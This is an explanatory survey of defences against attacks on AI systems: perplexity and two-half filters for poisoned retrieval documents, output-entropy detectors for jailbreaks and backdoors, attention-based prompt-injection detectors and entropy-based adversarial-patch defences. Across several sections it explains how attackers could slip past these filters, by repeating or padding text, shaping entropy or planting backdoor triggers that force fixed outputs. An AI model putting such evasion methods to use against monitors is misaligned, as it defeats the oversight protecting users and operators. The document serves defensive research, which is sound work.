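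Planted documents can outscore most clean documents and still have a lower mean perplexity if a few clean documents have very high perplexity. For example, if five clean documents score 8, 9, 10, 11 and 28, their mean is 13.2, but a planted document scoring 13.1 outscores four of them, for an AUROC of 0.8. The clean documents for Natural Questions must include such outliers, because their standard deviation was more than three times their mean. HotpotQA probably has some too. Medians would have described these collections better than means.

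On FiQA, a planted text has higher perplexity than a genuine one in only about one pair in five (AUROC 0.197). A filter that removes the documents with the highest perplexity would therefore remove genuine financial texts first, and the planted document would make up a larger share of what the model reads. This reversal reflects the texts themselves, unlike the AUROC of 0.05 for blocker documents, which came from the way the calculation was set up.

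*Beyond Explicit Refusals* attributes the reversal to DEJA's optimization, saying that this produces unusually coherent text that suits the financial domain. A simpler explanation is that a language model wrote the planted texts, and one model's prose tends to be easy for another to predict. The optimization rewards vague answers and has no term for perplexity. The planted texts have nearly the same mean perplexity in all three collections, so the differences in AUROC come mostly from the clean documents. An operator can't assume a filter that works on one knowledge base will work on another, even against the same attack.

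### Repeated text

Repetition can lower a document's perplexity further, because surprisal depends on the preceding tokens and a language model that has just read a sentence can easily predict a copy of it. The row of exclamation marks in some of Alon and Kamfonas's attack prompts had a perplexity below 18 for the same reason.

Suppose that a 30-token passage has a mean surprisal of 4 nats, which gives a perplexity of about 55. If the document contains four more copies and the tokens in these average 0.5 nats, the mean over all 150 tokens is

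(30 × 4 + 120 × 0.5) / 150 = 1.2 nats

Repeating the passage lowers the document's perplexity to about 3.3 without changing its claim. Under the same assumptions, even a garbled passage with a mean of 9 nats would have a perplexity of about 9. A windowed filter would still find the first copy, because the model cannot predict it. A program that looks for repeated passages would find the rest without a language model.

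*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against poisoned documents. In four of them, the planted texts repeated a passage between two and ten times.

### A threshold on each side

A filter could flag documents with unusually high or low perplexity. The upper threshold would catch gibberish, and the lower one would catch heavy repetition. If 1% of clean documents lie beyond each threshold, the filter wrongly flags 2% of clean documents, twice as many as it would with only the upper threshold.

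Fluent planted documents would still pass, because their perplexity isn't extreme in either direction. The AUROC roughly indicates how far the thresholds would have to move to catch them. The perplexities of DEJA's texts are tightly clustered, with standard deviations of about 2 on Natural Questions and FiQA. If these texts all had the same perplexity, the AUROC would equal the share of clean documents that score below them.

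- On Natural Questions, about 55% of clean documents would score below the planted ones and 45% above.
- On HotpotQA, about 76% would score below and 24% above.
- On FiQA, about 20% would score below and 80% above.

To catch the planted texts with a threshold on the nearer side, the filter would have to flag about 45%, 24% and 20% of clean documents respectively. The nearer side is the upper one on HotpotQA and the lower one on FiQA, so the operator would also need examples of the attack to know which to use. A strict lower threshold would probably also remove many documents that honest people wrote with a language model's help.

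### Comparing two halves of a document

Instead of asking whether a document is unusual overall, a filter can ask whether its parts match. Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks*, propose a defence of this kind called RAGuard. It retrieves 15 texts instead of five, to bring in more genuine ones, and splits each text into two halves. A reference model, usually GPT-2, then computes the mean surprisal of each half, f(first) and f(second). Two statistics come from these values:

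difference = f(first) − f(second)

maximum = the larger of f(first) and f(second)

RAGuard scores the two halves of a text separately. If a fluent first half averages 3 nats and a garbled second half averages 6.5, the difference is −3.5, which may be far outside the normal range. If both halves are garbled and average 6.5 nats, the difference is zero, but the maximum is still high. If both halves are fluent, neither the difference nor the maximum is unusual. Two copies of one sentence, one in each half, give a difference of zero because each copy is scored without the other.

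To find the normal range, RAGuard takes 1,000 random texts from the knowledge base. It flags a document if the difference falls in the lowest or highest 2.5% of this sample, or if the maximum falls in the highest 2.5%. RAGuard doesn't check the sample for planted texts. This hardly matters when 500 of 2.7 million texts are planted, as in the Natural Questions experiment, because most samples would contain none of them. In a small collection, however, planted texts could widen the normal range.

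A third test flags texts that are suspiciously similar to the question. Cheng and colleagues describe its threshold as the 97.5th percentile of similarity in the same random sample. That threshold would flag nearly every retrieved text, because the system retrieves the 15 most similar texts out of 2.7 million, so the experiments must have used a different one. Kumar and Sahaym, who built their own version of RAGuard, based the threshold on clean texts retrieved for other questions.

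The next table shows how these tests performed against PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants five texts per question to produce a chosen wrong answer. MS MARCO is a collection of web documents. Each cell lists the detection rate, then the false-positive rate.

| Filter | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text | 59.3% / 69.7% | 58.4% / 39.6% | 41.3% / 70.4% |
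| Windowed perplexity | 70.8% / 20.4% | 71.5% / 19.7% | 72.6% / 19.3% |
| Difference and maximum | 89.3% / 4.3% | 65.0% / 2.5% | 70.5% / 4.6% |
| Similarity to the question | 69.5% / 4.7% | 20.2% / 13.5% | 49.8% / 11.7% |
| All three RAGuard tests | 96.2% / 2.8% | 92.4% / 3.9% | 94.1% / 9.9% |

On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whole-text perplexity flagged a larger share of clean texts than of planted ones, so it did worse than random guessing. This agrees with the reversed ranking on FiQA. Comparing the two halves of each text worked much better, but on its own it missed about a third of the planted texts on MS MARCO and HotpotQA. With all three tests, the system answered at least 97% of questions correctly, compared with none without a defence.

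The low false-positive rates need independent confirmation, however, because the reported figures can't all come from the same texts and thresholds. RAGuard flags a text if any of its tests does, so it must flag at least as many clean texts as the similarity test alone. Yet on MS MARCO, it reportedly flagged 3.9% of clean texts, while the similarity test flagged 13.5%. On Natural Questions, the reported rate was 40% without the maximum and 2.8% with it, although adding the maximum can only cause more texts to be flagged. Kumar and Sahaym's version of RAGuard flagged an average of 9.8% of clean texts across four collections, close to the 10% that its percentiles allow in total.

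Cheng and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the share of questions that the system answers correctly. With five documents in the prompt, the printed bound never exceeds about 3%, whatever the tests' error rates. The bound also relies on the share of planted texts in the whole knowledge base, although an attacker writes them to be retrieved together for one question.

Two further experiments used rewritten attacks, which Cheng and colleagues call adaptive. In one, GPT-4 wrote new passages to support the wrong answer, and RAGuard caught 92% to 96% of them across five collections. In the other, people rewrote the planted texts by hand to resemble clean ones, and RAGuard caught 98% to 99%. The instructions to GPT-4 don't mention the filter, and neither experiment used RAGuard's scores to improve the texts. RAGuard also caught the hand-rewritten versions more often than the originals, so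 they don't seem to be a stronger attack. These results don't show how well RAGuard would work against an attacker who measures both halves and adjusts the text accordingly.

### How researchers build the test documents

High detection rates can also come from quirks of the test. PoisonedRAG's published code puts the exact target question at the start of every planted text. Genuine documents rarely contain a user's exact question, so a filter can score well by detecting only the question.

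Kumar and Sahaym confirmed that eight of the 21 evaluations in their survey used planted texts containing the question. Five used planted texts that stood out by their length or repetition. In one of these five, the planted texts had 119 to 162 words and every clean text had 100, so word count alone gave an AUROC of 0.999. Two evaluations used planted texts with none of these features. The remaining six, including the one by Cheng and colleagues, can't be classified from the published material.

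To measure how much the question matters, Kumar and Sahaym deleted it from the start of each of PoisonedRAG's original passages for Natural Questions and changed nothing else. The system still retrieved 93% of the passages for the intended question.

| Filter | Detection rate, with question | Detection rate, without question | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 0% | 0% | 0.5% |
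| RAGuard | 81% | 24% | about 6% |
| Simple check for the question | 100% | 12% | about 2.5% |

When manipulated texts contained a copy of the question, checking for that copy worked better than RAGuard. Deleting the copy lowered RAGuard's AUROC from 0.953 to 0.758. Much of this loss probably comes from RAGuard's similarity test, because a copy of the question makes a text very similar to the question. Deleting the copy also moves the point where RAGuard splits the text, so its comparison of the two halves may have become less accurate too.

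Blocker documents and DEJA's texts also begin with the question, so the simple check would probably catch many of them. But DEJA doesn't depend on including the question. On HotpotQA with Llama 2 7B, deleting it reduced the share of vague answers only from 81% to 74%.

Kumar and Sahaym's experiment was small, with 40 test questions per collection and between 21,000 and 34,000 documents. In a collection of millions, the system would retrieve fewer of the shortened passages because they would compete with more documents. Kumar and Sahaym used their own implementation of RAGuard, but ran the original code of two other defences, TrustRAG and RAGDefender, which look for groups of similar documents. Deleting the question had much less effect on these two defences when the five planted texts were certain to be among the candidates, because the texts still resembled one another, which is another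 peculiarity of this attack.

### When a good ranking gives a bad decision

In this experiment, the GPT-2 perplexity filter caught none of the planted texts because it flagged only scores above the 99th percentile of clean texts. The planted texts still tended to score higher than clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.773 with the question and 0.729 without it. Lowering the threshold to allow 5% false positives would have caught 19% of the planted texts with the question and 13% without it.

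In other cases the filter ranks texts well enough and only the threshold is wrong. Kumar and Sahaym generated planted texts for a medical collection from a template, and GPT-2 perplexity caught 94% of them. The planted texts were much shorter than the genuine ones. When Kumar and Sahaym padded them to a normal length with clean medical prose, the detection rate fell to 64%, although the AUROC was still 0.981. Allowing 5% false positives raised the detection rate to 91%. When the padding used the same words in random order, the filter caught every planted text. Perplexity is averaged over the whole text, so the padding determined the score, as ordinary text does when it surrounds a garbled suffix in a long prompt.

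A classifier that Kumar and Sahaym trained failed more severely. It caught all the short medical texts but only 1.4% of those padded with shuffled words, although its AUROC fell only to 0.953. The classifier had learned to treat short documents as suspicious, so the extra length made the planted texts look safe. Because its AUROC stayed well above 0.5, the level at which no threshold would help, a different threshold could have restored much of the detection rate. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier would have caught 68% of the padded texts.

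These thresholds came from at most 200 clean documents, so the 99th percentile depended on the second-highest score. A larger sample might have changed some detection rates considerably. The AUROC would have stayed the same, which is one reason to publish both figures.

Readers can't make this comparison from most evaluations. Of the 21 in the survey, only one gives any measure of ranking, and 12 give no false-positive rate at the threshold the defence uses. That rate can be high. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests on financial documents, TrustRAG caught 99% of the planted texts but also removed 66.5% of the clean ones.

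## Entropy of the model's own response

The filters described so far measure the input text or the model's uncertainty as it reads that text. A filter can also measure the model's uncertainty about its own next words as it starts to answer. Fluency alone then doesn't help an attack evade the filter, because the filter measures only the attack's effect on the answer.

Two detectors published in 2026 use the entropy of the model's own response, but they look for opposite signs. SENTRY raises an alarm when the model is unusually uncertain, and DualSentinel raises one when the model is almost completely certain for many tokens in a row.

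### High uncertainty as a sign of a jailbreak

In *Detection of Adversarial Prompts with Model Predictive Entropy*, Rubenbauer, Steindl and colleagues (2026) base SENTRY on a conflict between the model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak, which pushes it to comply. They expect the model to be confident when it answers a harmless question or refuses an openly harmful one, and less confident when a jailbreak makes it answer against its training.

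To measure this, SENTRY uses a score called TokenSAR, which other researchers developed to find false statements in model answers. The score gives more weight to tokens that matter for the meaning. A program removes each token from its sentence in turn and compares the shortened sentence with the original. The token's relevance is one minus the similarity of the two, and dividing by the sum of all relevances gives weights wᵢ that add up to 1. The score is then

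TokenSAR = Σ wᵢ · (−ln p(xᵢ | prompt, preceding tokens))

Suppose a response has three tokens with surprisals of 0.1, 0.2 and 1.5 nats and weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The plain mean is 0.6 nats, but TokenSAR is 0.96 because the token with the highest surprisal also carries most of the meaning.

Rubenbauer and colleagues call this quantity entropy, although the formula uses the surprisal of the tokens the model produced. In their experiments the model always chose the most probable token, whose surprisal can't exceed the entropy at that position. A TokenSAR of 0.15 corresponds to an average token probability of about 86%, and a score of 0.44 to about 64%.

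The main test ran 50 harmless prompts, 50 plain harmful requests and 50 jailbreaks on each of eight open models. The jailbreaks came from h4rm3l, a program that combines known tricks such as inserting random words or asking the model to play a character without restrictions. The table gives the average score of the middle half of each group, followed by the precision and recall of the resulting filter.

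| Model | Harmless | Plain harmful | Jailbreak | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.22 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.98 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 8B | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
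| Vicuna 13B | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| Falcon3 7B | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0.09 | – | – |

On the first six models, jailbreaks scored far higher than the other prompts. On Vicuna and Falcon3 they scored lower than harmless prompts, apparently for different reasons. Falcon3 refused every jailbreak, and a refusal is a stock phrase to which the model assigns high probability. Vicuna answered 96% of the jailbreaks, but it also answered 86% of the plain harmful requests. Rubenbauer and colleagues conclude that SENTRY works poorly on a model with little safety training because the jailbreak has nothing to conflict with.

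In a larger test with 200 prompts of each kind, the F1 score for jailbreaks was between 0.77 and 0.82 on the Llama models and Mistral, 0.59 on Vicuna and 0.35 on Falcon3. SENTRY also beat Llama Guard 3 on nearly every model, but Llama Guard judged only the same first ten tokens of each response, which may be too few to recognize a harmful answer. Relevance weighting helped on most models. Without it, precision on Llama 3 8B fell from 0.72 to 0.53 at the same recall, though the results on Llama 2 7B were identical.

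### Ten tokens and a quarter of the harmless prompts

Rubenbauer and colleagues first scored 250 tokens of each response and then tried ten. On Llama 3 8B, the typical jailbreak score went from 0.45 to 0.44 and the typical harmless score from 0.13 to 0.15, so the two stayed almost as far apart. They stopped at ten only because their check for refusals, a search for phrases such as "I cannot", needed that much text. A filter that decides after ten tokens needs little computation and can stop a harmful answer near its start.

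False alarms are a bigger problem. SENTRY's threshold is the 75th percentile of harmless prompts' scores, so a quarter of those prompts exceed it. CPD Online flagged a similar share of harmless prompts on Llama 2 7B, and SENTRY's alarms would be just as unreliable where attacks are rare.

The threshold also depends heavily on the sample. For Llama 3 8B, the 75th percentile was 0.21 with the 50 harmless prompts and 0.34 with about 2,000 others from a public collection. The typical score in the larger collection was 0.24, so a threshold of 0.21 would probably have flagged about half of it. A threshold of 0.34 would have missed slightly more than a quarter of the jailbreaks, since a quarter of them scored below 0.33. The 50 prompts therefore seem less representative than Rubenbauer and colleagues say.

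It is also unclear how much of the high uncertainty comes from a conflict with safety training. The 50 jailbreaks in each set shared a long wrapper and differed only in the request. For most models, the wrapper included an instruction to answer in an invented code, which could make the opening words hard to predict even for a harmless request. For the DeepSeek model, the lower and upper quartiles of the jailbreak scores were both 0.81, so at least half of the responses probably began with the same ten tokens. Scoring harmless requests inside the same wrapper would separate the two explanations, but the experiments don't include this control.

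Sampling several answers to the same prompt is another way to look for inner conflict in the model. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes an attempt to detect jailbreaks by semantic entropy, which groups the answers by meaning and computes the entropy of the groups. If half the answers are refusals and half are compliant, the entropy is 1 bit, and if all have the same meaning, it is zero. The project's list of likely pitfalls also applies to SENTRY. Difficult but harmless questions also produce varied answers, and an attacker could look for prompts that make the model comply consistently. A backdoor planted during training would remove the conflict altogether.

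### A run of near-certain tokens

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, trained into a model, that appears when the input contains a particular word or phrase, called the trigger. In *DualSentinel*, Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) consider backdoors and prompt injections that force the model to output a fixed text chosen by the attacker, such as a link. They reason that a model writing freely has many plausible next words at most positions, while a model reproducing a fixed text has only one. Training a backdoor directly raises the probability of each token in the fixed text, and an injected instruction to print that text turns the task into copying.

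Pang and colleagues found that entropy in ordinary responses rose and fell, sometimes briefly reaching zero. When an attack took effect, entropy dropped below about 0.01 nats and stayed there until the model had completed the target text, a pattern they call an entropy lull.

DualSentinel looks for lulls while the model writes. It takes the 20 most probable tokens at each position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1 and computes the entropy. It then averages the last five entropies and checks two conditions:

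- The average is at most 0.01 nats.
- The average lies within one standard deviation of the previous average, so the entropy is steady as well as low.

Six averages in a row that meet both conditions count as a lull. A shorter run also counts if it ends the response, since a fixed text may be only a few words long.

The limit of 0.01 is strict, since a token must have a probability of about 99.9% to meet it. A token with a probability of 99% has an entropy of at least 0.056 nats, so one such token among four completely certain ones raises the average to 0.011 and ends the lull.

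*ConfGuard* (2025), an earlier detector, counts consecutive tokens whose top probability exceeds a threshold. Pang and colleagues ran it with a threshold of 99% and a run of ten tokens. DualSentinel's six averages also span ten tokens, so its main run is no shorter. On short targets, DualSentinel caught 92% of attacks on average and ConfGuard caught almost none. DualSentinel's allowance for responses that end early probably explains most of that difference.

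### Changing the task

Lulls also occur in harmless responses, such as when the model writes an idiom or a common phrase. So when DualSentinel finds a lull, it stops the response and reruns the prompt with an added instruction in front, such as a request to rephrase the user's instruction creatively instead of carrying it out. A harmless lull should disappear because it came from the original task, while a backdoor trigger or injected order is still in the prompt and should produce the fixed text again. DualSentinel reports an attack only if the second run also contains a lull.

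Pang and colleagues tested this on following general instructions from Alpaca and summarizing news articles from XSum. The table shows the results for attacks whose target was a long sentence. Each range covers four types of trigger or injection, or two for the GPT models.

| Attack | Model | Detected, Alpaca | False positives, Alpaca | Detected, XSum | False positives, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
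| Backdoor | Llama 2 7B | 100% | 9–11% | 99–100% | 7–10% |
| Backdoor | Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 6–8% | 99–100% | 5–8% |
| Injection | Llama 2 13B | 87–97% | 16% | 88–100% | 3% |
| Injection | Qwen2.5 14B | 86–99% | 3% | 98–100% | 2% |
| Injection | GPT-4o | 96–100% | 5% | 100% | 0% |
| Injection | GPT-4o mini | 87–97% | 4% | 97–100% | 0.4% |

The detection rates are high, but the abstract's claim of "near-zero false positives" holds for only some of the results. On Llama 2 13B, DualSentinel flagged about one ordinary instruction in six. In a separate test, more than 14% of harmless prompts set off an alarm without the second run, and adding it cut that figure at least in half. ConfGuard detected slightly more of the long targets, but on the same instructions it had about twice as many false positives as DualSentinel on Llama 2 13B and five times as many on Qwen2.5 14B.

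DualSentinel adds little delay. Harmless responses took about 1% longer on average on the two Qwen models, and responses to attacks were slightly faster because the detector cut them short.

Pang and colleagues include a dishonest model developer among the possible attackers, but their detector relies on probabilities reported by the developer's own service. A developer who planted a backdoor could falsify them. The method is more reliable when someone else has altered the prompt on its way to an honest service. All the injections in these tests were in the user's message or the system prompt, not in emails or tool results.

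### Opposite signs in one filter

The two results are consistent because the attacks leave the model with different choices. A jailbreak is meant to elicit a harmful answer but doesn't fix its wording. If the model assigns a probability of 60% to a refusal and 40% to a compliant opening, the entropy is 0.67 nats. An attack with a fixed target leaves only one acceptable token at each position, and if the model assigns that token a probability of 99.9%, the entropy is around 0.01 nats.

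A filter for unknown attacks therefore needs a threshold at each end of the scale, and their false alarms add up. SENTRY's threshold flags 25% of harmless prompts, and DualSentinel flagged 3% to 16% of Alpaca instructions in the injection tests. If the two sets of flagged prompts didn't overlap, a combined filter would flag between 28% and 41%. Moving the thresholds further apart would lower that figure, but attacks that fall between them would pass, as fluent planted documents do with a two-sided perplexity filter.

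The direction of the entropy signal can also depend on the model, even for one kind of attack. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) measures how entropy changes inside the network, about 69% of the way through its layers. Jailbreaks were associated with a downward trend on Llama and Qwen3 models and an upward trend on Gemma. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best trend measure had a mean AUROC of 0.94, but this assumes that the operator already knows which direction to flag.

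An attacker who knew about these detectors could try to manipulate the statistic either one uses. SENTRY uses only the first ten tokens, and Rubenbauer and colleagues mention that some jailbreaks make the model open with a set phrase, which could be highly predictable whatever follows. They list attackers who optimize against the entropy score as a limitation but didn't test any. DualSentinel depends on an unbroken lull in entropy, which might never form if the attacker's target response leaves a little freedom in its wording. Pang and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks either. How much such changes would weaken the attacks themselves is unknown.

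### Quotations, code and tool calls

In much useful output, each token is nearly certain given the text before it. A model copies from its prompt when it quotes a contract clause, just as it does when it obeys an order to print a link. Code contains predictable text such as closing brackets, repeated variable names and standard opening lines. The wording of refusals is also highly predictable. On Llama 2 7B, responses to plain harmful requests had a typical TokenSAR score of 0.01, which corresponds to an average token probability of 99%.

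Changing the task may not prevent all of these false alarms. If the user's request contains the quotation, a creative rewording of the request may well repeat it. If the request is harmful, the model may refuse to rephrase it, using the same words as its first refusal. A false alarm on a refusal does little damage, since the user wasn't going to get an answer anyway, but one on a quoted clause interrupts legitimate work. Alpaca and XSum contain few long quotations, so the false-positive rates above may underestimate those for a legal or programming assistant.

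Agents produce even more text of this kind. To use a tool, an agent typically writes a structured call with a function name, fixed field names, punctuation and values copied from its input. An email address or file path can easily exceed ten tokens, which is long enough for a lull. A hostile call has the same format as a legitimate one and may differ only in the address, which the model copies with equal confidence. SENTRY would have a different problem, because the first ten tokens of a tool call may contain only formatting and a function name.

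These are predictions based on how the detectors work. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of output entropy as an injection detector for agents that call tools.

### Attention signals on agent tasks

The closest evidence concerns Attention Tracker, a detector that measures attention instead of entropy. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The model does this in many parallel units called heads, each with its own weights. For one head, let A(I) be the total attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the user's instruction and A(D) the total it gives to the data. The focus score is

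FS = A(I) / (A(I) + A(D))

If an attention head puts 0.3 of its attention on the instruction and 0.1 on the data, its focus score is 0.75. If an injected instruction in the data reverses these shares, the score drops to 0.25. Attention Tracker averages the scores of selected heads and raises an alarm when the average is low. It uses synthetic examples to select the heads, and reports that the selection carries over to other data.

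*Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) tested this claim on five models with up to 9 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.97 on short, single-turn injections but 0.57 on AgentDojo, only a little better than chance. On AgentDojo, Gemma 2 reached 0.83, while the other four models scored between 0.39 and 0.59. AgentDojo's tool results are much longer than the short injections, and the focus scores of its harmless and hostile cases largely overlapped.

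Length doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Kawasaki and Lee found that 42% of the heads in Qwen2 1.5B attended more to the user's instruction during an AgentDojo attack. Attention Tracker excludes such heads by design. Kawasaki and Lee therefore built AttnDA, which uses every head and weights each by how far its average score shifts under attack, relative to how much the score varies. The weights can be positive or negative.

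| Training data | Attention Tracker, AUROC on AgentDojo | AttnDA, AUROC on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic examples | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Three other benchmarks | 0.53–0.62 | 0.62–0.65 |
| AgentDojo itself | 0.62 | 0.94 |

AttnDA works well on AgentDojo only if it is trained on AgentDojo. An operator would therefore need labelled attacks on an agent much like their own, and the detector might fail again when the agent gets new tools. The experiment was also very small, with 51 cases split between training and testing. Resampling the test cases gave a 95% interval of 0.84 to 1.00 for the figure of 0.94, which doesn't include the uncertainty from training on so few examples.

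This evidence shows that an internal signal can separate attacks from benign inputs almost perfectly on short prompts, yet nearly disappear when the same kind of model reads long tool results. It doesn't show that output entropy fails in agents, but SENTRY's and DualSentinel's results come mostly from the easier setting of one prompt and one response.

### Successful and failed injections

Most evaluations of this kind count every injection as an attack, whether or not the model obeys it. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, separated successful injections from failed ones when they compared five internal signals on two newer models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. They used 2,000 injections per model, of which 800 succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma, and compared both the successful and the failed injections with the same 1,000 harmless prompts.

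The five signals tested were Attention Tracker, an exposure probe, role confusion, PIShield and J-Lens, none of which is output entropy. The exposure probe is a classifier trained to tell from the model's internal state whether it has just read an injection. Role confusion measures whether the model represents outside text as if it were a system message. PIShield is a classifier trained to separate clean from injected prompts, and J-Lens translates internal states into words to find concepts related to attacks.

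| Signal | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role confusion | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| J-Lens | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was the best of the five at detecting injections that worked, on both models, while PIShield was the best at detecting those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognize and so easy to reject, whereas a subtle one leaves a weaker trace of recognition but influences the answer more. But in an earlier experiment they cite, in 47% of 634 flagged turns, Qwen3-8B explicitly recognized the risk and still took no defensive action.

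The mix of outcomes affects the overall figures. On Gemma, 72% of the injections failed, so PIShield's overall AUROC of 0.935 mostly measures how well it finds attacks that the model resisted anyway. Attention Tracker's overall AUROC is only 0.707, although it does better on the attacks that did damage. Kawasaki and Lee didn't separate their results by outcome, so injections that the models ignored could partly explain Attention Tracker's poor result on AgentDojo.

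The comparison has its own weaknesses. All the prompts explicitly marked the boundary between the task and the outside text, which agents' inputs often don't, and there were no tool calls. Gupta and Tembey also replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions that succeeded. These versions all added a directive presenting the injected instruction as authoritative, and they make up 41% of the successful attacks on Gemma but 7% on Qwen. A detector might respond to that added text instead of to the attack's success, although the pattern on Qwen is harder to explain this way.

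Output entropy should be one of the signals that track whether an attack succeeds. A stretch of low entropy appears only if the model starts to produce the attacker's text, and SENTRY gave low scores to the jailbreaks that Falcon3 refused. However, this kind of filter can't act until the model has begun to respond. An agent would have to hold each tool call until the check was complete, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

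## Camera images with adversarial patches

A robot, a vehicle or an agent that works from screenshots relies on a vision model to interpret images. An adversarial patch is a printed or pasted region that makes the model misread the scene. An attacker might stick one on a traffic sign, or wear one on a shirt to avoid detection by a camera system. The attacker can choose any pixel values inside the patch but leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Attackers usually find patches by automated search, as they do adversarial suffixes, and many early patches look like brightly coloured noise.

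The simplest image filters just count pixel values, whereas perplexity filters need a language model to estimate how probable each token is.

### The entropy of an image region

In a greyscale version of the image, the entropy of a region is −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), where p(v) is the share of the region's pixels with grey value v. This is the same formula as for letters or tokens.

In a uniform region, every pixel has the same value, so the entropy is 0 bits. If the pixels are spread evenly over 16 grey levels, each level has a share of 1/16 and the entropy is 4 bits. Ordinary images have 256 grey levels, so the maximum is 8 bits. A window of 64 pixels can't exceed 6 bits, however, because it contains at most 64 different values.

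The entropy of a region's grey levels ignores where the pixels are. Sixteen equally common grey levels have an entropy of 4 bits whether they form a smooth transition from dark to light or random speckle. Entropy therefore measures how varied a region is, but a varied region, such as the smooth transition, can still be easy to predict.

Attackers can also measure entropy. The attack in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) computes the entropy around every pixel to find areas where people are unlikely to notice changes.

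### Jedi

In *Jedi*, Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023) introduced what they believe is the first defence to locate patches by entropy. They found that 50-by-50-pixel pieces of patches had a mean entropy at least 30% higher than pieces of ordinary photographs. When they searched for a patch, starting from a uniform image, its entropy rose quickly and approached that of random noise. They suggest that a patch has to pack a lot of information into a small area to override the rest of the image.

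Jedi works in three steps:

1. It slides a window over the image, computes the entropy at each position and keeps the areas above a threshold. The threshold depends on the entropy of known clean images and is adjusted to the current image, since a forest has higher entropy than a clear sky.
2. It discards small scattered areas, which are mostly the edges of objects. An autoencoder, a small neural network trained here on typical patch shapes, then fills in the remaining areas to estimate the full outline of the patch.
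3. It paints over the patch with colours from the surrounding pixels, a technique called inpainting. The vision model then processes the repaired image.

The table shows accuracy for the two classification tasks and average precision for the two detection tasks. Average precision combines precision and recall over many thresholds. The last column is calculated from the other three.

| Images and task | Clean | With patch | With patch, after Jedi | Share of loss restored |
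|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, classifying objects | 74.1% | 39.3% | 64.3% | 72% |
| Pascal VOC 2007, classifying objects | 72.2% | 26.9% | 66.4% | 87% |
| CASIA, detecting people indoors | 91.5% | 39.6% | 88.2% | 94% |
| INRIA, detecting people outdoors | 53.2% | 12.2% | 28.0% | 39% |

According to its abstract, Jedi detects 90% of patches on average and recovers up to 94% of successful attacks. A patch counts as detected if the area shared by the estimated and true outlines is more than half of their combined area. Jedi detected 87%, 91% and 93% of patches in three tests, which average to 90%. In a fourth test, with natural-looking patches on INRIA, it detected only 39%, which lowers the average to 78%. An older method that smooths areas with steep changes in brightness located 73% of the patches in the fourth test.

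Jedi was also more accurate under attack on ImageNet than three certified defences, which scored between 31% and 40%. Certified defences come with a proof that certain predictions will stay the same under any patch up to a given size. Jedi has no such proof, so its effectiveness against an informed attacker has to be measured.

### The cost of low entropy

Tarchoun and colleagues tried to evade Jedi with patches whose entropy stayed below a fixed limit, which in practice meant fewer distinct colours. On Pascal VOC, Jedi located these patches less often and repaired fewer of the images. But the attack's success rate fell from 64% to 8%, so few images needed repair. Jain and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they limited the perplexity of adversarial suffixes.

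This is better evidence than exists for most entropy filters, but it comes from one search method on one task. Small changes to a patch often leave its histogram entropy unchanged or make it jump, so the search couldn't use a gradient to lower entropy as it does to improve the attack. A better search might find low-entropy patches that succeed more often.

The test also covers only one way of evading the filter. Jedi looks for regions with more entropy than the rest of the scene, so an attacker can instead place the patch in surroundings where high entropy is normal.

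### Mutual information between neighbouring regions

A patch usually comes from a different source than the scene around it. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, use this difference to locate patches without training on examples of attacks. Their first measure is mutual information, the amount that knowing one region reduces uncertainty about another:

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A|B)

H(A|B) is the conditional entropy, the uncertainty about A that remains once B is known.

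Suppose two neighbouring windows are each half black and half white, so each has an entropy of 1 bit. If pixels at the same position in the two windows always match, one window determines the other, and their mutual information is 1 bit. If all four combinations of black and white are equally common, their mutual information is zero. An entropy map can't distinguish these cases. Jing and colleagues argue that leaves next to other leaves share information even when they look busy, while a patch shares almost none with its surroundings.

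By this argument, a patch should have low mutual information with its surroundings, but the published method keeps the areas with the highest values. PAD gets these values by averaging the mutual information between each window and its neighbours. The description may leave out a step that reverses the map, or the high values may come from estimation error. Two unrelated windows of 64 random pixels have a true mutual information of zero, but an estimate from their pixel counts would be about 5.5 bits, because almost every pair of values occurs only once. If PAD's windows are small, its map may therefore respond to busy areas much as an entropy map does.

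The second measure uses JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. Recompressing an image changes a region least when the new quality setting is close to the one previously used for that region. PAD recompresses the image at several settings and measures how much each pixel changes. A pasted patch stands out if its compression history differs from that of the rest of the image.

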